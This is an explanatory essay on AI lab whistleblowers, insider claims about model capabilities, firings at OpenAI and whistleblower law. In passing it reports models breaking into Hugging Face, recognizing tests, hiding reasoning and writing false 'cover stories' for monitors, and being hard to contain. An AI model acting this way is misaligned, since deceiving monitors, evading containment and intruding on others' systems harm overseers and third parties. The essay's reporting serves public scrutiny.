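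The following spring, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign and expected to lose his shares, but OpenAI let him keep them.

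On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," which VentureBeat reproduced in full. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks that they have little obligation to share. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

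The letter didn't disclose any AI capabilities, an omission Platformer raised in its headline, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories may have known alarming facts that their contracts stopped them from revealing, or they may have had only general worries. Readers couldn't tell which, and that was part of the signatories' complaint.

That summer, whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Their request is the clearest public example of a report to an authority, and it concerned a company practice. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman asking for details of OpenAI's whistleblower protections so that they could judge whether the federal government needed to step in.

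### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes Aschenbrenner's explanation in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner pointed to a memo he wrote about the company's security and his refusal to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. He also said that OpenAI had objected to his sharing a planning document with outside researchers, though he had removed what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

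In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with unusually specific forecasts. He expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher, and he expected the US government to take over advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028.

His forecast about graduates has held up well for exams, mathematics and programming, but less well for jobs that require learning over time. His other forecasts aren't due yet. Agents now do much of the routine work of AI research, but they still need human help with the most important parts. The government has not taken over AI development, but in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models, which few people in 2024 would have predicted.

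Very little of this depended on secrets. Aschenbrenner mostly extended public trends in computing power and the efficiency of training methods, so outsiders could check his reasoning in 2024 and his results later. He also started an investment fund based on these views, which gives him a reason to promote them. But unlike a company selling a model, an investor loses money by acting on forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

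### More than 1,100 employees

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. A less specific letter is easier for a thousand people to sign, which partly explains the large number of names.

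On capabilities, the letter said only that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research," which is an expectation rather than something a model had done. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which suggests the expectation was reasonable.

The letter was also hardly whistleblowing, since company leaders signed it, including Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing the same statement as the chief executive. The signatures are good evidence that many people at every level of the companies expected AI to speed up AI research. They don't show what share of employees thought so, because people who disagreed didn't sign.

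Some signatories went further in personal comments. Zhao wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that could outdo the best people on nearly every metric of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress "a shock." Dawn Song, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI* who now works at Meta, cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that agents can find and exploit flaws in real software.

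Song's comment is the most useful of these because anyone can look up the tests. Rahtz's has some value because forming expectations is part of an evaluator's job, but Rahtz doesn't say what those expectations were. Nobody can check Zhao's until he says how close "very close" is and which metrics he means.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," a warning that drew 142 million views.

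Coxon's accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes an interview in which Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would.

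His statements about capabilities were mostly predictions. He wrote that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight," as quoted in AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He made one factual claim about current models, that they recognize when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." The claim matters for judging models' capabilities because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use.

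Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is a personal estimate that can't be derived from a test. His admission that there was no plan is more informative, because he would know if Anthropic had one and had an obvious reason to keep quiet if it didn't.

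According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon later gave the BBC a worst case of two years, and six months to a year for one scenario involving swarms of agents. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute dismissed this kind of scenario as a distraction from real issues. Coxon was describing what might happen, not what he thought most likely, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong.

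### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI has given only a general reason for firing the three safety researchers. It announced a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It also told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees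 question the company's commitment to safety*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

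Wang's case was about an inbox that an executive had let her use for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and METR declined to comment. Korbak and colleagues gave far more detail, including the awkward fact that Wang had read the email, but they chose which details to give.

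The two sides disagree partly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. Written rules from August would largely settle that, at least for Korbak. They would be less relevant to Wang, whose dismissal, by both accounts, had nothing to do with METR. The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's two years earlier, since he and Balesni both thought they had removed the sensitive material before sharing documents with outsiders.

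The letter discloses a safety problem but contains no claim about how capable OpenAI's models are. Companies monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Korbak had investigated why this had become harder with "Astra-class models." Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said publicly that the method was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction," which supports the letter's main factual point, whatever the reason for the firings.

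The Information published an article on September 1 about a secret technique behind Astra that raised security concerns. The three fired safety team members denied being its source. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they worried the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the public will learn less about internal models even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings. On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

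### "Far more powerful" models

The broadest claim about internal models came from anonymous sources. On November 24, in another *Scoop* by Mills (2026), Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly," and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

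The sources also said that, in internal tests, the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to contain, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This agrees with what Korbak and colleagues had written about monitoring a month earlier.

In the statements Axios quoted, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security.

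The article gives no measurements of the unreleased models. Its best evidence of their ability is mathematical work that the companies had already announced. It does add that the version of Claude used for the Riemann proof was an unreleased research model. If that is correct, the proof did not come from Fable 5.2, which customers could already use.

Although the article is about models too dangerous to release, Mills also reports that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Doing so would be superintelligence, which is well beyond what AGI requires, so this doesn't show whether the companies have AGI.

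### Four tests of an insider's claim

Four questions help in judging what an insider says about a model's abilities:

- **Access:** Did the speaker use or measure the model, or only hear about it?
- **Detail:** Does the claim include something that others could check, such as a score, a date or a particular task?
- **Interest:** What does the speaker stand to gain or lose in money, reputation or influence?
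- **Confirmation:** Has later evidence supported the claim?

Coxon had direct access to the current models at two leading companies, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He is therefore a good witness to how those models behaved, but his access gave him only limited insight into systems that don't exist yet. His remark that models notice when they are being tested is specific enough for other researchers to check. Balesni studied the same behavior in earlier models before he joined OpenAI. The phrase "hack anything" is too vague to check, and no model could literally do it.

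Coxon's financial interest is unusually clear. Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has since gone public and become a $1 trillion company. Leaving may therefore have cost him a lot. He still owns OpenAI shares, which might lose value if governments slowed AI development as he hoped.

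The mathematical results of the autumn support Coxon's claim that progress was not slowing, but nothing has yet confirmed that superhuman systems are close. It is reasonable to believe his account of working with the models and to treat his timelines as one informed person's guess.

Axios's sources do worse on most of the tests. Some had direct knowledge, but others may have been repeating what colleagues told them, and readers can't tell how many did which. Two dozen sources are stronger evidence than one only if they learned the facts separately, and if they had all read the same internal memo, they would amount to little more than one source.

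"Far more powerful" is also too vague to check. It could describe a model that can replace most of the company's researchers, or one that works for twice as long as Fable 5.2 before failing, which is about what a three-month lead would imply at the recent rate of progress. An AGI skeptic could accept the milder version without changing their mind.

Anonymity also hides the sources' interests. Employees who own shares may benefit when people hear that their company has an extraordinary model, while those who want a pause have a reason to stress the danger. The proofs confirm that both companies had stronger models than they had released, but they don't show how much stronger those models are outside mathematics. The sources' claims could be tested better if the companies released the models or let evaluators publish scores for them.

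### Does alarm sell the product?

Skeptics suspect that warnings about AI are partly advertising, and AP notes that critics see them as a way to make the products "seem all-powerful." They have some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings multiplied.

Coxon said his post was "not a marketing stunt," and he had given up shares to write it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his shares. People don't usually risk their shares or jobs to advertise a former employer. The suspicion of marketing fits executives better, since they keep their shares and jobs whatever they say.

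A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Lemoine also lost his job after claiming that LaMDA was sentient, but that didn't show the claim was true. A claim that helps sales can also be true, as OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof was.

Warnings can also be bad for business. Few customers want an agent that breaks into another company's servers, and talk of extinction encourages lawmakers to restrict the product. The theory that warnings are advertising best explains vague claims of enormous power, which impress investors without admitting any particular fault. It is a much weaker explanation for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

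### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to an authority or to their employer. Coxon posted on X, Korbak talked to METR, and Mills's sources talked to a reporter, so these laws would have done little to protect them.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company |
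| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others, inside the company or to an authority |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, not a law | Employees and contractors, to regulators, Congress or their employer |

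California's law forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees for protected reports or to ban such reports by contract, as critics feared OpenAI's old agreements did. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on its response.

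Korbak, Wang and Balesni would probably have counted as covered employees because they worked on safety, but talking to METR isn't a protected report because METR isn't an authority. Coxon might not have been covered, since he worked on pretraining. Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report legal violations to the government.

The EU's rules cover more people, including job applicants and shareholders. They protect someone who goes to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. EU countries enforce these protections through their own national laws, which would be of little practical use to a researcher who lives in San Francisco and works for an American company.

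The US bill would fill some of these gaps. It would protect contractors, and it would cover reports of any substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. An employee who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

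None of these measures was written for someone who wants to tell the public how capable a model is. A company can legally have a model that can do most office work, and such a model does not necessarily endanger public safety. An employee who revealed the model's test scores could lose their job and be sued for breach of confidentiality.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can publish some information that employees can't. METR worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators can test a model themselves, compare it with others and explain their methods, which makes their findings much easier to check than an anonymous employee's claims.

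But a company decides what outside evaluators see and can remove information from their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman in September about reports that OpenAI had restricted the independent audit of its agents. NPR reported that the evaluators called that investigation "brief." An employee may know about something the company never showed the evaluators.

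Evaluators therefore depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions and tell them where to look. Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI says the firings haven't changed that. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the dangers of relying on companies to regulate themselves. If OpenAI's staff now hesitate to talk to METR, more access to the building or the computers won't fully make up for it.

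A congressional committee could subpoena the unpublished test results from the company or from the evaluators who saw them, and a confidentiality agreement would not excuse either from complying.
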